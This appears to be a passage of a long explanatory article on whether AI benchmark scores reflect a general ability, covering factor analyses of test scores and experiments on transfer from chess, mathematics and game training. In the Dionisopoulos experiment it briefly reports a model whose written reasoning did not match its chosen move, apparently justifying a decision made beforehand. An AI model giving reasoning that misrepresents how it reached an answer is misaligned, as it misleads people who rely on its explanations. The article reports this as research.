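| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1963 | 51 |
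| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1085 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 310 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | 1081 | 2 |

The correlation between chess ratings and Epoch AI's ratings across the ten models is 0.34, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. It rises to 0.54 without the three GPT models whose versions do not match, and falls to 0.13 without the three models that have played fewer than five games. These data are compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. For instance, Epoch AI rates DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.3 almost equally, but their chess ratings differ by 771 points. The two models have played only five games between them, too few for that difference to mean much.

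Some individual comparisons rest on more games. GPT-6 Astra is about equal at chess to Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model that is ten months older and scores 13 points lower on the index. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's models also got worse at chess for a time while improving elsewhere. GPT-5.5 came out four months after GPT-5.2 and did better on the index, but its chess rating is 571 points lower and barely above the random mover's. More frequent illegal moves could account for part of that drop, since GPT-5.5's first choice of move is legal 96.8 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent for GPT-5.2.

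As with human players, the correlation depends on which models are included. All ten are recent and capable, and this narrow range of ability probably weakens the correlation. Apart from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, every model on the leaderboard from 2023 or 2024 is rated below the random mover, and those models are also weaker than the ten at most other things. Adding them would probably make chess look like a much better guide to general capability, without making it any more useful for telling today's leading models apart.

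## Whether AI models that do well on one test do well on others

Across ten recent language models, chess ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. Scores on most benchmarks correlate much more strongly with one another. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models' scores.) At a correlation of 0.73, whichever of two models does better on one test will also do better on another about three times in four.

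Whether two tests cover the same subject makes little difference to how strongly their scores correlate. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Psychologists use the term *positive manifold* for a pattern in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in people's test scores in 1904.

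### How much the tests have in common

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, too many correlations to take in at once. *Principal component analysis* condenses them by finding the weighted total of the test scores that varies most from one model to the next, much as a single shirt size captures most of the variation in arms, chests and necks. This total is the first component, and the analysis calculates what share of all the variance it accounts for.

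Suppose there are k tests and every pair correlates at r. The analysis rescales each test to have a variance of 1, so the whole set has a variance of k. Since the tests are interchangeable in this example, the best total gives each one the same weight, 1/√k. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would inflate the variance.) The variance of the total is

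(1/k) × (k + k(k − 1)r) = 1 + (k − 1)r.

Dividing by k gives the first component's share:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If five tests all correlate at 0.875, the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.875) / 5 = 90 percent of the variance, compared with 44 percent if they correlate at 0.30. Researchers have reported a share of about 90 percent for language models and shares of about 44 percent for people. Five unrelated tests would still give 20 percent, since each test makes up a fifth of the total, so 44 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The calculation uses only the correlations, so a large first component can't explain why the tests correlate.

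### Models agree across tests more than people do

Ilić and Gignac (2024) conducted the largest study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near copies, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, specialist knowledge, reading and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people.

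Three studies from 2026 looked at newer models: Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*; Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*; and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

| Study | Systems compared | Tests | Variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
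| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models | 12 | 79% |
| People, for comparison | | | 40–50% |

These shares are only roughly comparable. Krakauer and Zhu's figures come from principal component analysis, while the others come from factor analysis, which excludes variation specific to a single test and so tends to give lower figures. With 12 tests at an average correlation of 0.73, the formula above would give 75 percent instead of Ilić and Gignac's 66 percent.

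Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. Half the tests Ilić and Gignac used had at least 300 questions, and a language model doesn't get tired or bored, so chance affects its score less. But the six shortest tests, with 52 questions at most, still correlated at 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human IQ test. For instance, none covered spatial ability. The verbal parts of a standard IQ test, which are also similar to each other, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so the gap is smaller when the human tests are more alike, but it doesn't disappear.

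Ilić and Gignac called their main dimension "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (what a model has already learned). Testing intelligence requires problems that are new to the test taker, and it is hard to know which problems are new to a model trained on much of the internet.

Krakauer argues that the main dimension has been weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among those from the following six months, and 64 percent among those released after that, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived. But the last figure comes from only four models. A rough calculation shows that with four models and four unrelated tests, the main dimension would account for about 60 percent of the variance on average by chance. So we can't infer from the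 64 percent whether the general dimension still existed, or how strong it was. The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 percent, is also based on few models, eight in the first period and seven in the second. Zhu's 79 percent comes from July 2026, long after reasoning models became common, so a collapse looks unlikely.

The number of smaller dimensions depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu kept only dimensions larger than random data would produce, as did Haznitrama and colleagues, and each study found one. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon and colleagues (2025) used a looser rule, keeping any dimension that accounted for more variance than a single test. They found eight across 44 benchmarks, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement. Their wider choice of tests may also have contributed to the higher count.

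### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

If one dimension captures most of the variation, it makes sense to give each model a single number. This is difficult because developers run different models on different tests. They stop using old benchmarks once the best systems get nearly everything right, so a model from 2021 and one from 2026 may have no test in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumed that

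score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. An old model scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. A new model scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 1 unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty. A third model scores 95 percent on the easy benchmark and 50 percent on the hard one, so its capability is about 3 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard benchmark's. The hard benchmark must therefore be about 3 units more difficult than the easy one, and the new model about 3 units more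 capable than the old one, though the two models never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would fit the scores equally well, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

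The method assumes that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is not literally true. Claude models did better than their number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that even the gaps between models have no natural size, because they depend on the assumed shape of the curve. On this curve, going from 50 to 73 percent counts for about as much as going from 88 to 95 percent. Another curve might fit the scores just as well and give different gaps. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the scores only rank the models.

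The choice of scale affects claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rose in roughly a straight line. They also compared it with the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Each extra unit of capability multiplied the time horizon by about 40. The same models therefore seem to improve steadily on one scale and exponentially on the other, and neither scale is more natural than the other. The choice of scale doesn't affect rank correlations, because we only need to know the models' order to find out whether those that lead on one test also lead on another.

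### Unrelated skills that improve together

Two skills can correlate strongly even if being good at one doesn't help with the other. The table gives invented scores for eight language models.

| Model | Year | Chess puzzles | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 2024 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 2024 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 2026 | 60 | 60 |
| F | 2026 | 60 | 70 |
| G | 2026 | 70 | 60 |
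| H | 2026 | 70 | 70 |

Among the 2024 models, the better and worse translators both average 35 on the chess puzzles. Translation and chess scores are also unrelated among the 2026 models. Yet across all eight models the two scores correlate at 0.90, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 0.90) / 2 = 95 percent of the variance. This correlation arises only because the 2026 models score higher on both tests. The developers may have improved the two skills separately, by hiring chess players for one and translators for the other.

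Real models also improve quickly over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between a measure of capability and release date across 757 models. To see how much of the agreement between tests comes from this improvement, researchers predict each model's score from its release date and analyse only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In the invented table, this means subtracting 35 from every 2024 score and 65 from every 2026 score, and the correlation drops to zero.

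In real data, much of the agreement between tests remains after the time trend is removed. When Krakauer removed it from the five tests, the average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made the same adjustment in a factor analysis, and the main factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of that fall is very uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once for each reasoning setting, the share fell by 24 points.

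Models released at about the same time also differ in size, because companies sell small, cheap models alongside large ones. Among 577 of the models that Ilić and Gignac studied, general ability correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. Kearns (2026) concludes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor on one leaderboard seems to be largely a stand-in for size.

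Adjusting for size and date can remove the general ability we want to measure. If a larger network learns chess, translation and everything else better, then size is a cause of that ability. So is a new training method that improves every skill at once. The adjustments do show, though, that test scores can correlate much more strongly across several years of models than among the models a customer might choose between today.

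### One cause or many shared parts

Spearman thought that every test score combined one general ability with a skill specific to that test. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, had realised by 1914 that the data did not require this explanation. Thomson proposed that the mind has a great many small components, and that test scores correlate because each test draws on a large sample of them.

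Suppose there are 100 equally important components, unrelated to one another, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 components on average, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.60. With 12 such tests, the first principal component will account for (1 + 11 × 0.60) / 12 = 63 percent of the variance in scores, close to what Ilić and Gignac found. But the chance that any given component appears in all 12 tests is 0.60<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.2 percent. The 12 tests therefore most likely have no component in common, even though the analysis yields a strong general dimension.

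In a language model, such components might include understanding a long question, keeping track of several conditions, doing arithmetic and giving the answer in the required form. Many benchmarks require most of these.

Krakauer suggests that scores could also correlate because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. This can't be the whole explanation, because if every model had learned exactly the same things from that text, they would all get the same scores and there would be no differences to correlate. Shared data can contribute only if some models have learned more from it than others.

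Scores on different tests may also rise together because developers work on many skills at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possibilities. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each skill takes separate work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Good hotels similarly tend to have both comfortable beds and good breakfasts, even though improving one doesn't improve the other.

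Epoch AI's own analysis gives a little support to the contingent view. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied. A second component separated models that were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. It was much smaller than the first, and barely larger than chance would produce. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Their developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on coding and AI agents, which apparently did not make them exceptional at mathematics.

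A better check is to give models a test that developers have had little reason to prepare for. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles that closely tracks IQ in people. Across ten models, scores on the picture version of Raven's correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. A combined score from all three psychological tests correlated with the same average at 0.86.

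Correlations between test scores can't show which explanation is right, because each explanation can produce the same correlations. But the explanations predict different results when a developer improves one skill. If a single ability lies behind the scores, the other skills should improve too. If the skills rely on overlapping components, only tasks that use the same components should improve. If the correlations are contingent, the other skills might not improve at all.

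### Adding a chess engine

All eight systems in the invented table are language models. Adding a chess engine that scores 100 on the puzzles and 0 on translation would lower the correlation from 0.90 to −0.10, even though the language models' scores stay the same. If the table had 80 language models in the same pattern, adding the engine would lower the correlation only to 0.69.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that a general factor describes a group of systems and cannot by itself show that any one of them is general. Psychologists can try to test a representative sample of people, but AI systems have no natural population, so whoever compiles a leaderboard decides which ones to compare. Chess engines never appear on these leaderboards because they can't read the questions.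 The strong correlations between test scores therefore hold among systems built to do many things, and they can't show whether a machine that is good at one thing will usually be good at others.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose measuring each system's generality separately. Suppose a test has as many easy tasks as hard ones. One system solves every easy task and no hard ones, while another solves half of the tasks at each level of difficulty. Both solve half of the tasks overall, but the first is more general because it handles everything up to a certain difficulty, whereas the second may fail at an entire subject. By this definition, a system can be general but weak or, like Deep Blue, highly capable but narrow.

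Even with chess engines left out, how closely results on different tests agree depends on which language models are included. Epoch AI points out that the time-horizon results it used run from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will finish in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark it used, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests. The same effect, called range restriction, makes intelligence look almost irrelevant among chess masters.

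### When one score can stand in for many

In the invented table, every 2026 model beats every 2024 model at both skills. Someone replacing a 2024 model with a 2026 one could choose by translation score and be sure the new model would also be better at chess. But the translation score wouldn't help them predict which of two 2026 models is better at chess.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Zhu used a model's average on the other 11 tests to predict its score on each of four benchmarks based on paid work or on using software tools. The average accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and three separate factor scores accounted for 81 percent, so using a single number lost little. But the typical error was still almost half a standard deviation. If the average predicted that one model would beat another by half a standard deviation, that prediction would be right only about three times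 in four. Predictions about close rivals from the same month would probably be worse, because the 96 versions in the study spanned several generations.

One score can substitute for many when the systems are all general-purpose language models, differ widely in age or size, and are tested on a task that resembles those already in the set. It is better for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them. Comparing models of similar ability, or judging them on unusual tasks such as chess, requires a direct test.

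## Whether training a model on one task improves it at others

When scores on two benchmarks rise together, a single ability may explain both gains, or developers may have worked on each skill separately. Researchers can check more directly by training a model on one task and testing it on others, as they did with children by teaching them chess. The largest school trial found no lasting benefit outside chess. The results for language models are more mixed, and some of the gains are large.

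### How developers train a model on a task

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text and then train it further on particular tasks, mostly in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they show the model good answers and adjust its parameters to make similar answers more likely. An example for chess might be a position followed by a strong move and the reasons for it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

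Suppose a model sees a chess position and writes four answers, each with some reasoning followed by a move. A chess engine estimates the chance of winning after each move as 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. A widely used method compares each answer with the rest of its group:

(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the four answers get 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes all of the first answer more likely and all of the last one less likely, including the reasoning, which nobody has graded.

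If a model's answer to a chess problem included a check for undefended pieces, training on that answer may lead the model to check its work more often, which could help it with mathematics too. If the model instead found the move by recognising a familiar arrangement of pieces, training will make it better at recognising that arrangement, which is unlikely to help with anything else.

### ChessArena's training experiment

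Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was among the weakest players in ChessArena. They fine-tuned it on conversations about chess, then on selected answers from ChessArena games, and finished with reinforcement learning scored by Stockfish. Its chess rating rose from 1335 to 1776. When given a list of legal moves, it chose one of the three best moves in 40 percent of positions, up from 13 percent.

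They then tested the model on six benchmarks unrelated to chess. For comparison, they fine-tuned one copy on chess before training it on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and gave another copy only the mathematics training.

| Test (percent correct) | Before training | Chess only | Chess fine-tuning, then mathematics | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 25.9 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 28.0 |
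| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 18.6 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.3 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| CruxEval (working out what code does) | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 85.2 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 85.5 |

Liu and colleagues report that chess training improved logic, mathematics and programming. The table supports only the first of these.

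AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, and another 30 of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse. If a model can solve a share p of all such problems, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from the choice of n problems is about

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 30 problems, the standard error for a model that solves 60 percent is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points, and for one that solves 19 percent it is about 7 points. Using the same problems before and after training removes some of this error, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. But the score rose by only 0.7 points, or about a fifth of one problem, which is no evidence that training on chess helped with mathematics.

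The evidence on programming is also weak. Chess training alone did not change the LiveCodeBench score. Liu and colleagues point out that a copy fine-tuned on chess and then trained on mathematics, code and chess scored 30.5 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for one trained on mathematics and code. All their LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a test of 131 problems, in which case the difference would be three problems.

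The score on medium-sized ZebraLogic puzzles rose from 12 to 55 percent, a gain much too large to be chance. Each puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in traits such as name, job and favourite food, and the model has to work out from the clues who lives where. Before training, the model tended to restate the clues and jump to an answer that contradicted some of them. Afterwards, it worked in stages, tried different arrangements and often checked its answer against the clues.

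Most of this gain did not depend on reinforcement learning in chess, since reinforcement learning in mathematics instead still brought the score to 42.4. Without the chess fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in mathematics brought it only to 28.0. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have prepared the model to benefit from the reinforcement learning that followed, whichever subject it was in.

That could have little to do with chess. The second set of fine-tuning examples came from games between language models, so Qwen3-8B may have picked up other models' way of working through a problem. Chess training may even have brought out a habit that the model already had in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long working before it answers. Liu and colleagues tested it with that mode off.

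In the school experiments, an active control group learned checkers, which gave the children the same novelty and attention without the chess. The equivalent here would be to fine-tune another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same models' answers to, say, chemistry questions, with the same number and length of examples. That copy would then get the same reinforcement learning. If its ZebraLogic score rose as much, the improvement did not depend on chess. The copy trained only on mathematics cannot serve as this control because it had no fine-tuning stage.

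### When a model knows too little chess

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three small models on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles and compared two ways of scoring moves. One gave 1 point for the best move and 0 for any other. The other scored each move by its estimated chance of winning. Two of the three models learned nothing useful from the first method, perhaps because a weak player rarely finds the best move. If all its attempts score zero, none is better than average and training has nothing to reinforce.

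The models improved with the second method but levelled off at solving 25 to 30 percent of puzzles, compared with 60 to 80 percent for human experts. Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. These two wrote more thorough analyses, but neither solved more puzzles and one did worse.

The models seemed to be limited by their lack of chess knowledge. Hwang and colleagues gave the original models a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. None of the models got a single answer right. The versions trained to follow instructions picked the better of two moves 52 to 54 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The first test is strict, since one misplaced piece makes the whole answer wrong, but a model that can't follow five moves would gain little from a careful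 method of comparing moves.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) started with Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, one of the models that had failed those two tests. They fine-tuned it on about 120 million tokens, mostly chess, before any reinforcement learning. It then did better on several chess tasks than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with roughly 17 times as many parameters.

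Dionisopoulos and colleagues also compared two kinds of chess data. One version of the model learned to name the best move immediately, and the other learned to write out the best line of play, four to six alternating moves. Both became about equally strong. But after reinforcement learning, the first version often gave reasoning that did not match its move, according to another language model that judged the answers. Its moves had still improved, and its answers had not become longer. The researchers suggest that this version may have been justifying a move it had "already decided" on.

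Both teams studied mainly chess, so their results are only indirect evidence about transfer. If a model's written reasoning does not produce its moves, better moves are not evidence of better reasoning and give less reason to expect improvement at other tasks. The skill could be narrow even within chess. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' best model played full games poorly against o3, possibly because its training had emphasised positions from the middle and end of the game.

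### Training on mathematics

Mathematics is a better test of transfer in one respect, because models already know a lot of it and can improve a great deal. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and ran each experiment three times. Scores rose steadily on four other mathematics tests, from school word problems to AIME, but barely changed in programming and science. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, the kind that chess training had helped Qwen3-8B solve.

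Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted this pattern of plenty of near transfer and hardly any far transfer. But the result depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

| Test (score out of 100) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
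|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

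Both models improved at mathematics. On planning, science and common sense about time, Qwen improved and Gemma declined, while the reverse happened on software tools. A study of only one model could therefore have concluded that training on mathematics improves planning or that it harms it, depending on which model was tested.

Qwen may have improved more widely partly because it started as a base model, trained to continue text, whereas Gemma had already learned to follow instructions. Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of short questions about a passage, rose from 11.8 to 53.6. A model that can do competition mathematics can presumably read a short passage, so the low initial score probably came from giving answers in the wrong form.

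Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model tends to use. Mathematics training would then raise the score on another task if it made the model use a strategy that task needs more often, and lower the score if it made the model use that strategy less. To test this, they collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after training, and had a language model sort the answers by approach. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7.

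About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These approaches were not necessarily new. If the original model used an approach once in 50 attempts, there would be a 72 percent chance (0.98<sup>16</sup>) that it would not appear in any of the 16 answers.

Giving the original model many more attempts at each problem provides a better idea of what it could already do. On AIME 2024, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16 to 33 percent. But when Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90 percent of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved only 83 percent. The original could already solve almost every problem that the trained model could, and training made the model more reliable. The lower score is weak evidence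 that training reduced the range of problems the model could solve, because the difference is only two of 30 problems, and on AIME 2025 the trained model solved two more than the original.

Training can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen almost always failed, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent.

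### Training on puzzles and games

Several teams have tried the opposite direction, from puzzles to mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles whose solutions must satisfy several conditions at once. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent.

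That is a large improvement, but it may not make the model much more reliable. If every problem were equally hard, solving 36 percent of them within 32 attempts would require a success rate of only 1.4 percent per attempt, up from 0.5 percent. The paper argues that any transfer must come from operations that puzzles and mathematics share. The model could also have learned to write longer answers or to keep going after a mistake, and its original training presumably included plenty of mathematics.

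Self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, also works for language models. *Stratagem* (2026) describes SPIRAL, an earlier system from 2025 in which models improved their reasoning by playing simple text games against themselves. SPIRAL rewarded only winning, which can teach a model knowledge that helps in just one game, such as the fact that a king beats a queen in a card game. *Stratagem* therefore adds rewards for reasoning that looks abstract enough to use in other tasks, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

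In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) come closest to using an active control. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems, with largely the same training settings. All three copies and the original then answered the same 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles in algebra, geometry, logic and other areas.

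| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games raised the score by 7.4 points compared with no training. Without the other two copies, researchers would have credited that whole gain to playing games. But training on mathematics raised the score by 6.3 points, so 1.2 points could be due to anything special about the games. Most of the benefit came from something that both kinds of training provided.

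Even the 1.2 points are uncertain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 2.0, but this reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. They compared a single training run of each kind, so another run on the same games might have turned out better or worse. The Italian experiment had the same weakness because it had only one class for chess and one for Go.

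The game-trained copy also did not improve at every kind of reasoning. On 183 competition mathematics problems, it scored 78.4 percent and the original scored 78.6 percent. On two tests of repairing real software, it scored 2.4 points lower than the original on one and 0.9 points higher on the other, and both differences could be due to chance.

### Skills, habits and what a trained score means

Experiments on models have a major advantage over school trials because researchers can copy a model exactly, so the trained and untrained versions start out identical. They also avoid the problem of pupils working harder because a visitor made the lessons fun. But training can still have something like a placebo effect, because almost any reinforcement learning may teach a model to finish in time and to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, and both raise scores on unrelated tests.

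The models also had far more practice than the children. The English pupils had 30 hours of chess. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, each model produced about 1.6 million answers over 200 rounds of training, with 512 problems per round and 16 answers per problem. If far transfer only requires enough practice, models are much more likely to show it than children are.

Unlike a child learning chess, a model trained on one task can also lose other skills, because the same parameters serve every task. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 40,000 worked mathematics answers written by another model, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 30.5 to 8.9 and its ToolUse score from 43.3 to 9.3. A model that improves on one benchmark may therefore have lost skills that nobody has tested.

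The evidence so far suggests that much of the transfer between tasks comes from habits, such as working in stages and checking the result, and less from new skills. One way to test this would be to tell the untrained model to check its work and let it write as much as it needs. If it then matched the trained model, the training would have drawn out an ability the model already had, which would still be useful.

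These results don't support the idea that a single ability determines all the scores, since training on one task would then improve the others too. They fit better with the idea that different tasks require overlapping sets of skills. For example, checking every condition matters in both chess and zebra puzzles, but it is little help to a model that doesn't know the relevant mathematics. The largest model in these experiments had 72 billion parameters, and the leading companies' models may respond differently.

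A score from targeted training can be misleading even about the trained task. After chess training, Qwen3-8B had a ChessArena rating of 1776, while GPT-4.1, OpenAI's much stronger general-purpose model, had a rating of 1686. Qwen3-8B also solved more chess puzzles, 10.5 percent against 7.2 percent. Both models had a list of the legal moves. When Liu and colleagues removed the list, GPT-4.1 solved 15.9 percent of the puzzles and the chess-trained model solved 3.4 percent.

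## Tests of how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A chess rating doesn't show how much of a model's skill came from targeted practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, found the same fault in most AI benchmarks. He argued that developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

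Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a good response to every situation it has encountered and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything else.

Chollet thinks we can safely infer intelligence from chess skill in people, because nobody is born knowing the game. A strong player must have learned it, using abilities they could have used to learn other things. This overstates the case, since chess skill is only weakly related to cognitive ability and people can also gain skill through practice. But the contrast with machines holds, because in Deep Blue's case only the engineers had abilities that could have been used to solve other problems.

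### Skill compared with what it took to get it

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. The definition takes account of what the system knows at the start (its *priors*), what it learns from practice (its *experience*), and how much the final test differs from that practice (the *generalisation difficulty*). The full formula has weights for different tasks and averages over different courses of training. Without them, it says that intelligence is the average, over all the tasks, of

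skill × difficulty / (priors + experience).

Suppose two systems learn a new card game, and both end up winning 80 percent of their games against the same opponent. Each starts with 10 units of useful knowledge. The first gains 10 more units from practice and the second gains 990. If the difficulty is 1 for both, the results are

0.8 / (10 + 10) = 0.04 and 0.8 / (10 + 990) = 0.0008.

The two systems score the same, but the first learned 50 times as efficiently as the second. The gap in efficiency is actually wider, because the second system has already encountered most of the situations in the final games. If that makes the games half as difficult for the second system, the first is 100 times as efficient.

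Chollet measures these units of knowledge with algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general procedure can find that length, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system. A practical test has to keep priors and experience roughly equal across the systems it compares instead of measuring them.

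Chollet presents this as a useful definition, not the one true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. An experienced doctor who is slow to learn new things may still be excellent at diagnosis, which matters more to a patient. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal.

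### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right.

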